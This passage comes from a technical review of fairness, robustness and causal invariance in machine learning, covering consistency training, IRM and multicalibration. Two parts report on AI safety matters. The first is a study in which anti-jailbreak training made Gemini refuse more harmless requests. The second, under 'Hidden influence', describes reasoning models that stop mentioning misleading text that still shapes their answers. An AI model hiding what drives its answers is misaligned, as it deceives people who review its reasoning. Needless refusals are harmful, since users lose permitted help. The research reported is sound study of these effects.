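$$\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\Big)^2,$$

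and it does the same under the man's prompt. Any constant bonus that the reward model gives to one prompt cancels out, because both scores in the difference use that prompt.

Of the five training methods, this one got the best grades for treating people alike in longer answers, and the model kept most of its gain in helpfulness. The bias still grew during training, but more slowly. The grades are rough because the three language models that assigned them had only fair agreement beyond chance. Each also graded one response at a time, so it could not compare the woman's answer with the man's.

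### Training a model to ignore irrelevant text

Consistency training is a more general way to make a model ignore part of a prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies it to sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's wrong opinion, and to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. In the simplest version, engineers record the model's answer to a prompt without the irrelevant text, then train the model to give the same answer when that text is added. Another version matches the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally, instead of its words.

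On one set of harmful requests, matching the words cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also answered substantially fewer harmless requests that looked harmful.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, averages over two test sets each | Matching words | Matching internal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 5.7% | 38.1% |
| Harmless requests answered | 75.5% | 88.3% |

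Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals. They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much information in general.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this worry in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They compared four kinds of consistency training by training two small models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "I believe the answer is B". Ideally, the models would resist wrong hints but still benefit from correct ones.

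The training did not selectively reduce the influence of wrong hints. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint on more than half of the questions they would otherwise have got wrong. After training, correct hints had lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues had decided to call a method selective only if correct hints lost at most half as much influence as wrong ones, a ratio of 0.5 or less. The actual ratio was between 1.10 and 1.36 in seven of the eight combinations of model and method. In the eighth it was 3.55, because the training barely reduced the influence of wrong hints.

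The training goal explains much of this result. A model that ignores every hint, right or wrong, meets the goal perfectly. The hint was correct in 239 of the 1,213 training questions, but in 144 of those one model's recorded answer disagreed with it, so the training rewarded that model for rejecting a correct hint. When Gupta and colleagues corrected these recorded answers, the model kept more of the benefit of correct hints but became worse at resisting wrong ones.

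About 80% of the hints in the training data were wrong and none came with evidence, so it made sense for the model to learn to ignore them all, whereas a patient's sex is a good reason to change some doses. The experiment therefore shows that consistency training does not by itself teach a model to tell useful information from misleading information. It does not show that training on names and pronouns would make medical answers worse.

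The training also worked much less well when the hint no longer came before the question, as every hint in training had. When the hint came at the very end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the influence of wrong hints. An engineer who trains a model to ignore names at the start of a prompt should therefore also test it with names at the end.

### Hidden influence

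A model may also learn to stop mentioning something that still influences it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. After training that matched whole responses, the models mentioned the misleading text much less often, even when it had changed their answer. If the same happened with race, a medical model could stop mentioning a patient's race in its reasoning while race still affected its advice, and a doctor reading the reasoning would not notice.

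Imran and colleagues propose matching only how often the model gives a particular answer. Let $p$ be the share of responses that follow the misleading text, and let $p_0$ be the share that give the same answer without it. Each response receives the reward

$$-(p-p_0)(T-p),$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response gives that answer and 0 if it does not. If $p$ is 40% and $p_0$ is 5%, following the misleading text earns −0.21 and resisting it earns +0.14. The reward disappears once the two shares are equal. Nothing in it depends directly on what the reasoning mentions.

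With this method, the models still mentioned most kinds of misleading text about as often as before, though one model mentioned the kind used in training less often. But the method does not solve the problem of selectivity. When Gupta and colleagues tested it alongside three others, correct hints lost their influence under it too.

### Sorting the prompts first

Engineers could instead decide in advance which prompts should get the same answer. Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts this way. Race or sex should make no difference in 67% of the pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions. It should make a difference in 15%, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. Either approach is acceptable in the remaining 18%, such as requests for advice before a blind date.

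They then trained the model on a mixture of prompts but applied the penalty only to pairs where the answers should match. The table compares the result with ordinary reinforcement learning on a similar mixture.

| | Ordinary training | Training with the selective penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Graded quality of answers where race or sex matters | Fell | Stayed near its starting level |
| Accuracy on questions that require different treatment | Rose | Lower than with ordinary training |
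| Accuracy on questions that require equal treatment | Fell | Stayed near its early level |
| Gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions | Grew | Grew to the same level |

Demir and colleagues conclude that the model seems to learn when to use demographic information. The first row supports this for longer answers, but the second suggests that the penalty also made the model less likely to recognize real differences. The experiment covers one small model, two sexes and two races, and a larger model might better distinguish when to use demographic information.

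The sorting also depends on judgements that people could dispute. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned the labels under a policy the team developed with experts. In one pair, a white user and a Black user ask how to reach a long-term savings goal. The trained model suggested Black-led banks and community programmes only to the Black user, and the graders marked this kind of difference down. Some users would find the suggestion helpful, while others would resent the assumption that they needed different advice.

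When either answer could be right, a model can leave the choice to the user. Wang and colleagues give the example of machine translation. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", so a translation program can show both.

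## Can the conflicts be resolved, and does that take causal knowledge?

Demir and colleagues sorted their prompts before training, so that the model had to ignore race and sex only where these made no difference. Binkyte and colleagues propose a general way to do such sorting, which they call selective invariance. An engineer draws a causal graph, decides which paths an attribute may influence the prediction through, and blocks the others. Binkyte and colleagues argue that this can soften or resolve the conflicts between fairness, robustness, privacy, explainability and accuracy.

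### The argument for selective invariance

In their view, goals conflict because the usual methods treat every correlation alike. A demographic parity penalty penalizes any link between age and predicted risk, whether it comes from ageing kidneys or from an insurer's rules. Adding privacy noise to every feature obscures useful signals along with sensitive ones. Standard training has the opposite flaw because it uses every correlation.

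Statistics alone cannot show which of these correlations are causal. Suppose patients with a certain type of insurance return to hospital more often. The insurer may refuse to pay for follow-up visits, or poverty may lead both to that insurance and to poor health. Records of insurance and readmission can look the same in both cases, but switching insurance would change a patient's risk only in the first. An engineer has to learn which case applies from experiments or from people who know the hospital.

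Binkyte and colleagues concede that a single goal on a fixed dataset may need no causal model. They argue that one is needed when several invariances must hold together, because the engineer must then know which correlations are shortcuts and which reflect stable mechanisms. They also cite Richens and Everitt's (2024) theorem that agents that are robust across environments must have learned a causal model of the world. That theorem concerns agents that cope with a very wide range of changes, and a model that only has to work at five similar hospitals may need much less causal knowledge.

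Part of the proposed solution is to measure "interventional accuracy", which is a model's performance under the changes it should withstand, instead of on data like its training data. A model that ignores a shortcut may lose no accuracy on this measure. But a hospital whose patients and equipment stay the same would still see lower accuracy in practice.

### A simulated hospital

Binkyte and colleagues illustrate the argument with 6,000 simulated patients. The task is to predict who will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. $A$ is the patient's age group, and $E$ is one of three hospitals. $X_1$ is a laboratory value that rises with age, and $Z$ is a type of insurance that is more common in one age group. $X_2$ is an artefact in the records, such as a quirk of the imaging equipment, that depends only on the hospital. A patient returns if

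$$1.5\,X_1 + 1.5\,Z + 0.2\,A + \text{policy}(E) + \text{noise}$$

exceeds a cut-off. The policy term is 0.2 at the first hospital, 0.8 at the second and −0.3 at the third.

| Path | How the simulation classifies it |
|---|---|
| Age → laboratory value → readmission | Fair |
| Age → insurance → readmission | Unfair |
| Age → readmission | Unfair |
| Hospital → readmission | Legitimate, because hospital policies really differ |
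| Hospital → artefact | Spurious, because the artefact does not affect readmission |

They compared five methods, averaged over five random starts.

| Method | What the model receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Age, laboratory value, artefact, insurance | Competitive accuracy, but worst on fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Privacy noise | The same features, with random noise added to each | Less accurate, and an attacker could still infer insurance |
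| Parity penalty | Laboratory value, artefact, insurance | Fair, but less accurate and more reliant on the artefact |
| Training across many hospitals | Laboratory value, artefact, insurance | Best on robustness |
| Causal graph | Laboratory value, hospital | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

As their argument predicts, the parity penalty made the model almost ignore insurance but also weakened the legitimate influence of the laboratory value. In the graph, insurance was both an unfair path and the secret an attacker wanted to learn, so removing it helped both fairness and privacy.

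### Where the causal method's lead came from

Binkyte and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and acknowledge its limits. It uses one linear model with one set of numbers, and the causal method receives the true causal graph, which no real hospital has.

Three of the causal method's four wins follow from the way the simulation measures success. Explainability is the share of the variation in predictions that comes from the laboratory value and the hospital. The causal method uses only those two inputs, so it automatically scores 100%. The simulation measures fairness by switching a patient's insurance and checking how much the prediction changes. The causal model never receives insurance, so its prediction cannot change. For privacy, an attacker sees the prediction and the laboratory value and tries to guess the patient's insurance. The causal model's prediction does not help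 the attacker, because it depends only on the laboratory value, which the attacker already has, and the hospital, which is unrelated to insurance.

Blocking the unfair paths cannot explain the causal method's higher accuracy. In this simulation, insurance affects readmission as strongly as a one-unit change in the laboratory value, so discarding it loses useful information. The causal method was probably more accurate because only it received the hospital as a feature. The other methods had to infer the hospital from the artefact, which averages 0, 1.5 and 3.0 at the three hospitals. The policy term rises and then falls across those hospitals, and a logistic regression that gives the artefact a single slope cannot reproduce that pattern. A fair test would give the hospital variable to standard training too.

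The method that scored best on robustness also had an advantage in training. For this test, the other methods trained on two hospitals and predicted readmission at the third. The winning method trained on four additional simulated hospitals and minimized the loss at whichever hospital had the highest loss. It also trained on copies of patients with redrawn insurance types. Making these copies required knowing that insurance is a proxy for age, but not knowing the full causal graph.

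The equations also show that dropping age and insurance does not completely block the unfair paths, a problem the fairness score misses. The laboratory value is correlated with age, so a model trained without age and insurance gives it extra weight in their place, just as car colour stood in for group membership in Kusner and colleagues' insurance example. Suppose the laboratory value has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each age group. In a linear version of the simulation, age then accounts for 0.16 of the value's total variance of 0.41, and about 39% of the unfair difference between the age groups returns through the laboratory value. The graph is still useful for identifying which variables are unfair. Instead of deleting them, an engineer could avoid the problem by training with age and insurance included and then setting each to one value for everyone when making predictions.

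### Learning what is stable from several environments

If nobody knows the graph, a model might still discover stable features by comparing environments. The best-known method of this kind is invariant risk minimization (IRM). It looks for a representation $\Phi$ and a final layer $w$ that solve

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimizes } R_e(w\circ\Phi) \text{ in every environment } e.$$

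Suppose a mark left by the scanner is a strong sign of pneumonia at North and a weak one at South. The best final layer would give the mark different weights at the two hospitals, so a representation that includes it fails the condition. Fluid in the lung is an equally strong sign at both, so the representation can include it. IRM requires the same representation to imply the same risk at both hospitals, which resembles calibration by group with hospitals in place of groups. It does not require patients at the two hospitals to look alike, as the adversarial methods described earlier do. Because the exact problem is hard to solve, engineers usually add a penalty that grows with how much changing the final layer would improve predictions in each environment.

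Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, used IRM to detect toxic comments on news sites. They built training data in which toxicity correlated with mentions of a demographic group. In one training environment, 80% of comments were both toxic and about the group, or neither. In the other, 90% were, but in the test data only 10% were. Each cell below gives the result for standard training, then for IRM.

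| Comments about | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy on the test data | Equalized odds gap on the test data (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3% / 80.6% | 48.2% / 58.1% | 49.6 / 29.8 |
| Muslims | 84.7% / 81.1% | 48.6% / 57.0% | 48.8 / 32.5 |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% / 78.7% | 55.7% / 60.5% | 38.2 / 23.6 |
| People with mental illness or learning disabilities | 83.0% / 80.3% | 63.0% / 62.5% | 26.9 / 25.0 |

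For three of the four groups, IRM improved both accuracy and fairness on the test data, as we would expect from Makar and D'Amour's theory when only the association changes. But guessing would be 50% accurate, because half of the comments were toxic, and Adragna and colleagues estimate that a fully invariant model could reach 80%. They also chose both methods' settings partly by accuracy on the test data, which an engineer preparing for an unknown environment cannot do.

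They then investigated which stable feature IRM had found by representing each comment as either the sum or the average of its word vectors (lists of numbers that encode the words' meanings). The main difference is that a sum grows with the length of the comment. IRM reached 62.3% on the test data with sums and exactly 50% with averages, so it had apparently learned to use comment length. Length was stable in these data, but it does not make a comment toxic, and it would predict toxicity poorly on a site that limits how long comments can be.

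### Too few hospitals

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM can also use unstable features. In their linear model, IRM finds the best stable predictor if there are more training environments than independent shortcut features, and otherwise relies on shortcuts. The proof assumes unlimited data from each environment, so adding patients from the same hospitals does not help.

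A small example shows why. Suppose half of the patients at each hospital are sick, and each X-ray contains two artefacts, its brightness and the position of a label, each with a standard deviation of 1. Sick patients average 2 on brightness and 1 on position at the first hospital, and 1 and 2 at the second. Healthy patients average the negatives of these values. Each artefact alone predicts sickness differently at the two hospitals, so IRM would reject it. But their sum averages 3 for sick patients and −3 for healthy ones at both hospitals, so it looks stable.

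A model that used only this sum would misdiagnose about 2% of patients. A model that used a real sign of disease, averaging 1 in the sick and −1 in the healthy, would misdiagnose 16%, so IRM's objective favours including the sum. At a third hospital, where sick patients average −1 on both artefacts, the model based on the sum would misdiagnose 92%. If the training data had included this hospital, no combination of the two artefacts would have looked stable, and IRM would have rejected both.

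IRM has a worse problem with nonlinear models such as neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that such a model can almost satisfy IRM's condition and match the best stable predictor on the training data, yet behave like a model trained the standard way in environments that differ enough from the training environments. If the shortcuts reverse there, its accuracy can fall almost to zero. This can happen because the penalty constrains the model only where there are training data.

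Binkyte and colleagues take this result as a reason to collect data from more varied environments. Their simulation was an easy case, with six training hospitals and a single artefact. In *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues instead suggest grouping similar environments and requiring invariance only within each group when the environments have too little in common.

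### Do causal features work better in new places?

Another approach is to let experts choose the causes of the outcome and train a model on those alone. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks with real data, including diabetes, income, voting and hospital readmission. For readmission, they judged 5 of the 46 features to be clearly causal. In all 16 tasks, models trained on every available feature were more accurate than those trained only on causal features, both in the original environment and in new ones. The drop in accuracy between environments was also no smaller for the causal models. IRM and similar methods, which Nastl and Hardt could test on eight of the tasks, typically did no better than standard models trained on causal features.

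Nastl and Hardt say their findings are consistent with causal theory but show that its assumptions rarely hold in data like these. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of the tasks where causal features did worst. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as place of birth in the income data, had a less stable relationship with the outcome than the other features. Either the labels were wrong, or unrecorded factors influenced both the features and the outcome.

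They also simulated a case where causal features do win. The outcome is

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ contains the others, and $s$ is 1 in training. When $s$ stayed at 1, the model with all features was more accurate. When $s$ became −1, the causal model was. We can work out where the advantage changes hands. If $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are unrelated, the extra squared error is proportional to $(1-s)^2$ for the model with all features and to $s^2$ for the causal one. The causal model is therefore better only if $s$ falls below one half. The other features have to lose more than half of their predictive strength before it pays to drop them.

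So selective invariance should allow a model to use effects as well as causes. A diagnosis depends on symptoms, which are effects of the disease, and many symptoms look the same everywhere. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. Doctors know that one symptom looks different in the new population but are unsure about another. The causal graph then leaves two candidate models, one that uses only the causes of skin cancer and one that adds the uncertain symptom. A few local patients with known diagnoses can help decide between them.

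Kostin and colleagues worked out how many patients this takes in linear regression. Leaving out constant factors, a hospital with $n$ labelled patients can find the best of $k$ candidate models if the others have squared errors larger by at least $\log(k)/n$. With 8 candidates and 200 patients, that is about 0.01. If the difference is smaller, no algorithm can choose reliably. With 20 features, getting within 0.05 of the lowest possible error takes on the order of $20/0.05 = 400$ patients if the hospital learns a model from local patients alone, but in favourable cases it takes on the order of 20 if the hospital chooses among good candidates. These results also assume plenty of data from the original hospital and limited differences between the two populations.

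Approximate causal knowledge can help too. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that builds new features for tabular data, using a rough causal graph as a guide instead of a strict rule. Its models kept 91% to 95% of their original performance when they were applied to data from Texas or Ohio instead of California, or from 2018 instead of 2014. In two of these three tests, a competing system that relied on correlations did worse than a model with no new features.

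### Wrong graphs and the meaning of race

If the causal graph is wrong, selective invariance can preserve an influence it was meant to remove. Suppose engineers classify the path through the laboratory value in the readmission example as fair, but the value is worse in some patients because they could not afford earlier treatment. Selective invariance would then preserve the effect of unequal care. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They suggest using partial graphs and combining the causal knowledge of language models, which is imperfect, with algorithms that infer graphs from data. In Nastl and Hardt's tests, several classic algorithms for inferring graphs either failed to run or chose features that worked no better than the experts' choices.

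Race makes it harder even to decide what the graph should contain. An arrow from race to income could represent the effects of skin colour, ancestry, a name, a neighbourhood or the treatment of someone's grandparents. Researchers disagree about whether traits that nobody can change in an experiment count as causes. Nastl and Hardt mention this debate when discussing sex, which they decide to treat as a cause. The readmission simulation avoids the problem by assigning each patient to an age group at random.

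In *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, an earlier version of the argument, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) suggest that a causal model of the COMPAS data might reveal over-policing of Black neighbourhoods as a confounder, a common cause that creates a misleading association. But if race affects where people live, and the neighbourhood affects how often police arrest them, over-policing lies on a path from race to recorded reoffending. An analyst would have to decide whether that path is fair, and estimate how much of the racial difference in recorded reoffending it explains, before knowing what to correct.

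One solution is to replace race with something an experimenter can change, such as the name on a job application. This gives the counterfactual a clear meaning, but like the substitution tests for language models, it misses disadvantages that have already shaped the application.

Causal graphs can also help engineers study the training process, where this difficulty does not arise. In *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) applied 12 fairness methods at varying strengths to three datasets. They then learned a graph of how the methods affected measures of fairness, accuracy and robustness. Engineers can use such a graph to trace a trade-off to its source. The trade-offs depended strongly on the choice of fairness measure. Ji and colleagues also call the conflict between fairness and robustness inevitable, but results from three datasets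 cannot establish that.

### Training for the worst-off group

Several remedies need group labels or local data but no causal graph. Standard training minimizes the average loss, which a large group dominates. Worst-group training instead solves

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;R_g(f),$$

where $R_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. In practice, the algorithm keeps increasing the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. Suppose that 90% of patients belong to the first group, and that one model misclassifies 5% of this group and 25% of the other, while a second model misclassifies 10% and 18%. Standard training prefers the first model, with an overall error of 7.0% against 10.8%. Worst-group training prefers the second.

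This goal does not reward harming one group merely to close a gap. It can still leave predictions for other groups worse than they need to be if the worst-off group's outcomes are hard to predict for reasons no model can fix, such as careless diagnoses. Someone also has to name the groups in advance. In Yang and colleagues' chest X-ray study, a method of this kind closed the gap between age groups at the hospital where the models were trained, but fairness there often did not reliably predict fairness at other hospitals.

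### Fairness under reweighting

A fairness constraint could also allow for changes in the population. Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, found that reweighting the defendants in the COMPAS data raised a model's demographic parity gap from at most 2 points to at least 20, even though the distribution of each separate feature barely changed. In their remedy, one algorithm looks for the weights that make the model least fair, and another adjusts the model in response.

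Their formal definition allows any weights, and only a model that gives everyone nearly the same answer can be fair under all of them, as in Agarwal's proof about private algorithms. So in their tests, they limited how far each person's weight could move from the normal value and kept each group's total share fixed.

Even small changes to the weights can make equal flag rates unequal. Suppose a model flags 50% of women and 50% of men, and each person's weight may rise or fall by 20%. Raising the weights of flagged women and unflagged men, and lowering the others, produces flag rates of 60% and 40%. The same happens with any model that flags half of each group. A model can become less vulnerable only by flagging very few people or nearly everyone, or by deciding partly at random, all of which make its predictions less informative. Mandal and colleagues' method produces a randomized model,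 which was fairer under reweighting on most of the four datasets but reduced accuracy on the original data by up to 5% to 10%.

### Calibration in many groups at once

Calibration by group usually covers a few large groups. Multicalibration extends it to many overlapping groups, such as older women with diabetes. An algorithm searches for a group and a range of scores where the average prediction is wrong, corrects those predictions, and repeats the search.

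The corrections do not reduce accuracy on the data where the algorithm makes them. If predictions are too low by $\alpha$ on average in a set containing a share $s$ of patients, raising them by $\alpha$ lowers the mean squared error by $s\alpha^2$. If the algorithm starts by predicting a 50% risk for everyone, its mean squared error is 0.25. If it corrects only sets that contain at least 5% of patients and have an average error of at least 10 percentage points, each correction lowers the mean squared error by at least 0.0005, so it stops after at most 500 corrections.

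Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) proved in *Universal Adaptability* that such a model can also give accurate averages for populations it has never seen. Suppose a new population differs from the old one only in how common each kind of patient is, and let $w(X)$ be the weight that turns the old population into the new one. If the model's errors average to about zero under that weight, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(X)Y] \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(X)f(X)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f(X)].$$

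In the earlier example, the disease rates at two hospitals, 14% and 22%, differed only because the second had more old patients. A model that gives everyone a 14% risk is calibrated at the first hospital but wrong at the second. A model calibrated within each age group predicts 10% for the young and 30% for the old, so its average prediction at the second hospital is 22% without any adjustment. Multicalibration prepares a model for many such weights at once. Kim, Kern and colleagues show that the resulting estimate can be about as accurate as one made specifically for the new population.

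The guarantee holds only if the same features imply the same risk in both places and the weights are among those the model was trained to handle. It fails, for example, if doctors at the new hospital diagnose the disease differently. It also covers average risks, not error rates. When base rates differ, a multicalibrated model will usually still miss more sick patients in one group than in another, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies.

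### Local recalibration and monitoring

A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere can correct it with its own data. If only the base rate has changed, from $p$ to $p'$, the hospital can multiply the odds of each predicted risk by

$$\frac{p'/(1-p')}{p/(1-p)}.$$

For example, if the base rate falls from 30% to 10%, a predicted risk of 50% becomes about 21%. The hospital can make this correction separately for each group. If the disease looks different in the new patients, the formula does not work, and the hospital has to compare predictions with actual outcomes.

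Such comparisons require many patients. To estimate a detection rate of about 80% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 250 sick patients from each group. If 10% of patients are sick, that means about 2,500 patients per group. For a group that makes up 5% of all patients, the hospital would need to see about 50,000 patients in total. A smaller hospital might need years of use to detect a serious failure in that group, or might never detect it.

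Acting on predictions also changes the outcomes used to monitor the model. If nurses visit patients with a high predicted risk of readmission and the visits help, fewer of those patients return, so correct predictions look like false alarms. The hospital could give a random sample of patients ordinary care and measure the model's errors among them, but it would have to justify withholding the visits.

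### Are the conflicts worth resolving?

Some researchers think the theorems make the conflicts look larger than they are in practice. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied several public-policy tasks and found almost no loss of precision when they equalized detection rates across groups after training, according to the summary in *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025).

This is plausible because such a correction mainly affects people near the cut-off. Suppose a city can help 500 families, and 300 of those it selects need help, a precision of 60%. To equalize detection rates, it replaces 20 families that each have a 48% chance of needing help with 20 that each have a 42% chance. It then reaches about 1.2 fewer families in need, and precision falls to 59.8%. The loss would be larger if the groups' detection rates were further apart or if the model separated people more sharply. The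 result also does not apply to demographic parity, where Zhao and Gordon's bound grows with the difference in base rates.

Dai and Xiao also cite Bell and colleagues (2023), who examined 18 real datasets and found that many models come close to satisfying several incompatible fairness criteria if small differences are acceptable. How small the differences can be depends on the base rates. With a precision of 80% and 20% of cases missed in both groups, Chouldechova's formula gives false-positive rates of 8.6% and 6.7% for base rates of 30% and 25%. A tolerance of 5 points would allow this 1.9-point gap, but not the gap of more than 6 points in the earlier example, where the base rates were 30% and 10%.

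Dai and Xiao go further and argue that conflicting goals are valuable. Different fairness criteria express different people's values, so dropping a criterion excludes the values of the people who support it. A concept such as fairness is also too broad for one measure to capture. They recommend keeping several measures, setting a tolerance for each, and recording what each one assumes. Following this advice could have prompted Amsterdam to check how its correction affected parents.

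Their third argument is that training for conflicting goals can stop a model from exploiting shortcuts. They cite a medical-imaging study in which privacy protection lowered performance by 2% at the original hospital and raised it by 5% at an outside one. This may sometimes happen, but in the intensive-care study by Schrouff and colleagues, enforcing equalized odds in one set of units made the model less fair in another. Dai and Xiao accept that diverse measures represent people's values, and that inconsistency is only a common consequence of that diversity. Their proposal leaves open who sets the tolerances and which goal to relax when no model meets them all.

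### Disagreements about facts and about values

Binkyte and colleagues also accept that a causal graph cannot settle every dispute, since people may consider it unfair to use even a causal relationship. We can tell the two kinds of conflict apart by asking whether the conflict would remain if everyone knew exactly how the data came about.

| Conflict | What better knowledge or data could settle | What people would still have to decide |
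|---|---|---|
| Women are sicker than men in one hospital's records | How much comes from referrals and how much from biology | Whether a model may use the biological part |
| Caseworkers' records show more problems in one group | Whether the records are right | How many wrongful investigations are acceptable |
| Groups really differ in how common a disease is | Nothing that would make demographic parity compatible with perfect accuracy | Whether parity is worth the extra errors |
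| Privacy hides a pattern that only five patients share | Whether more records of such patients exist | How much privacy patients should give up for better predictions |

The readmission example contains both kinds. Suppose researchers established that a certain type of insurance raises the risk of readmission from 15% to 30% because the insurer pays for fewer follow-up visits. Half of the patients have this insurance. A model that ignores insurance type gives otherwise identical patients a risk of 22.5%. If the hospital sends a nurse to everyone above 25%, the patients who need the visit most won't get one. But if an insurer used the same model to set premiums, ignoring insurance type would protect those patients from paying more because of the poor care they already receive. The causal graph is the same in both cases, but whether the path through insurance is unfair depends on what the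 prediction is used for.
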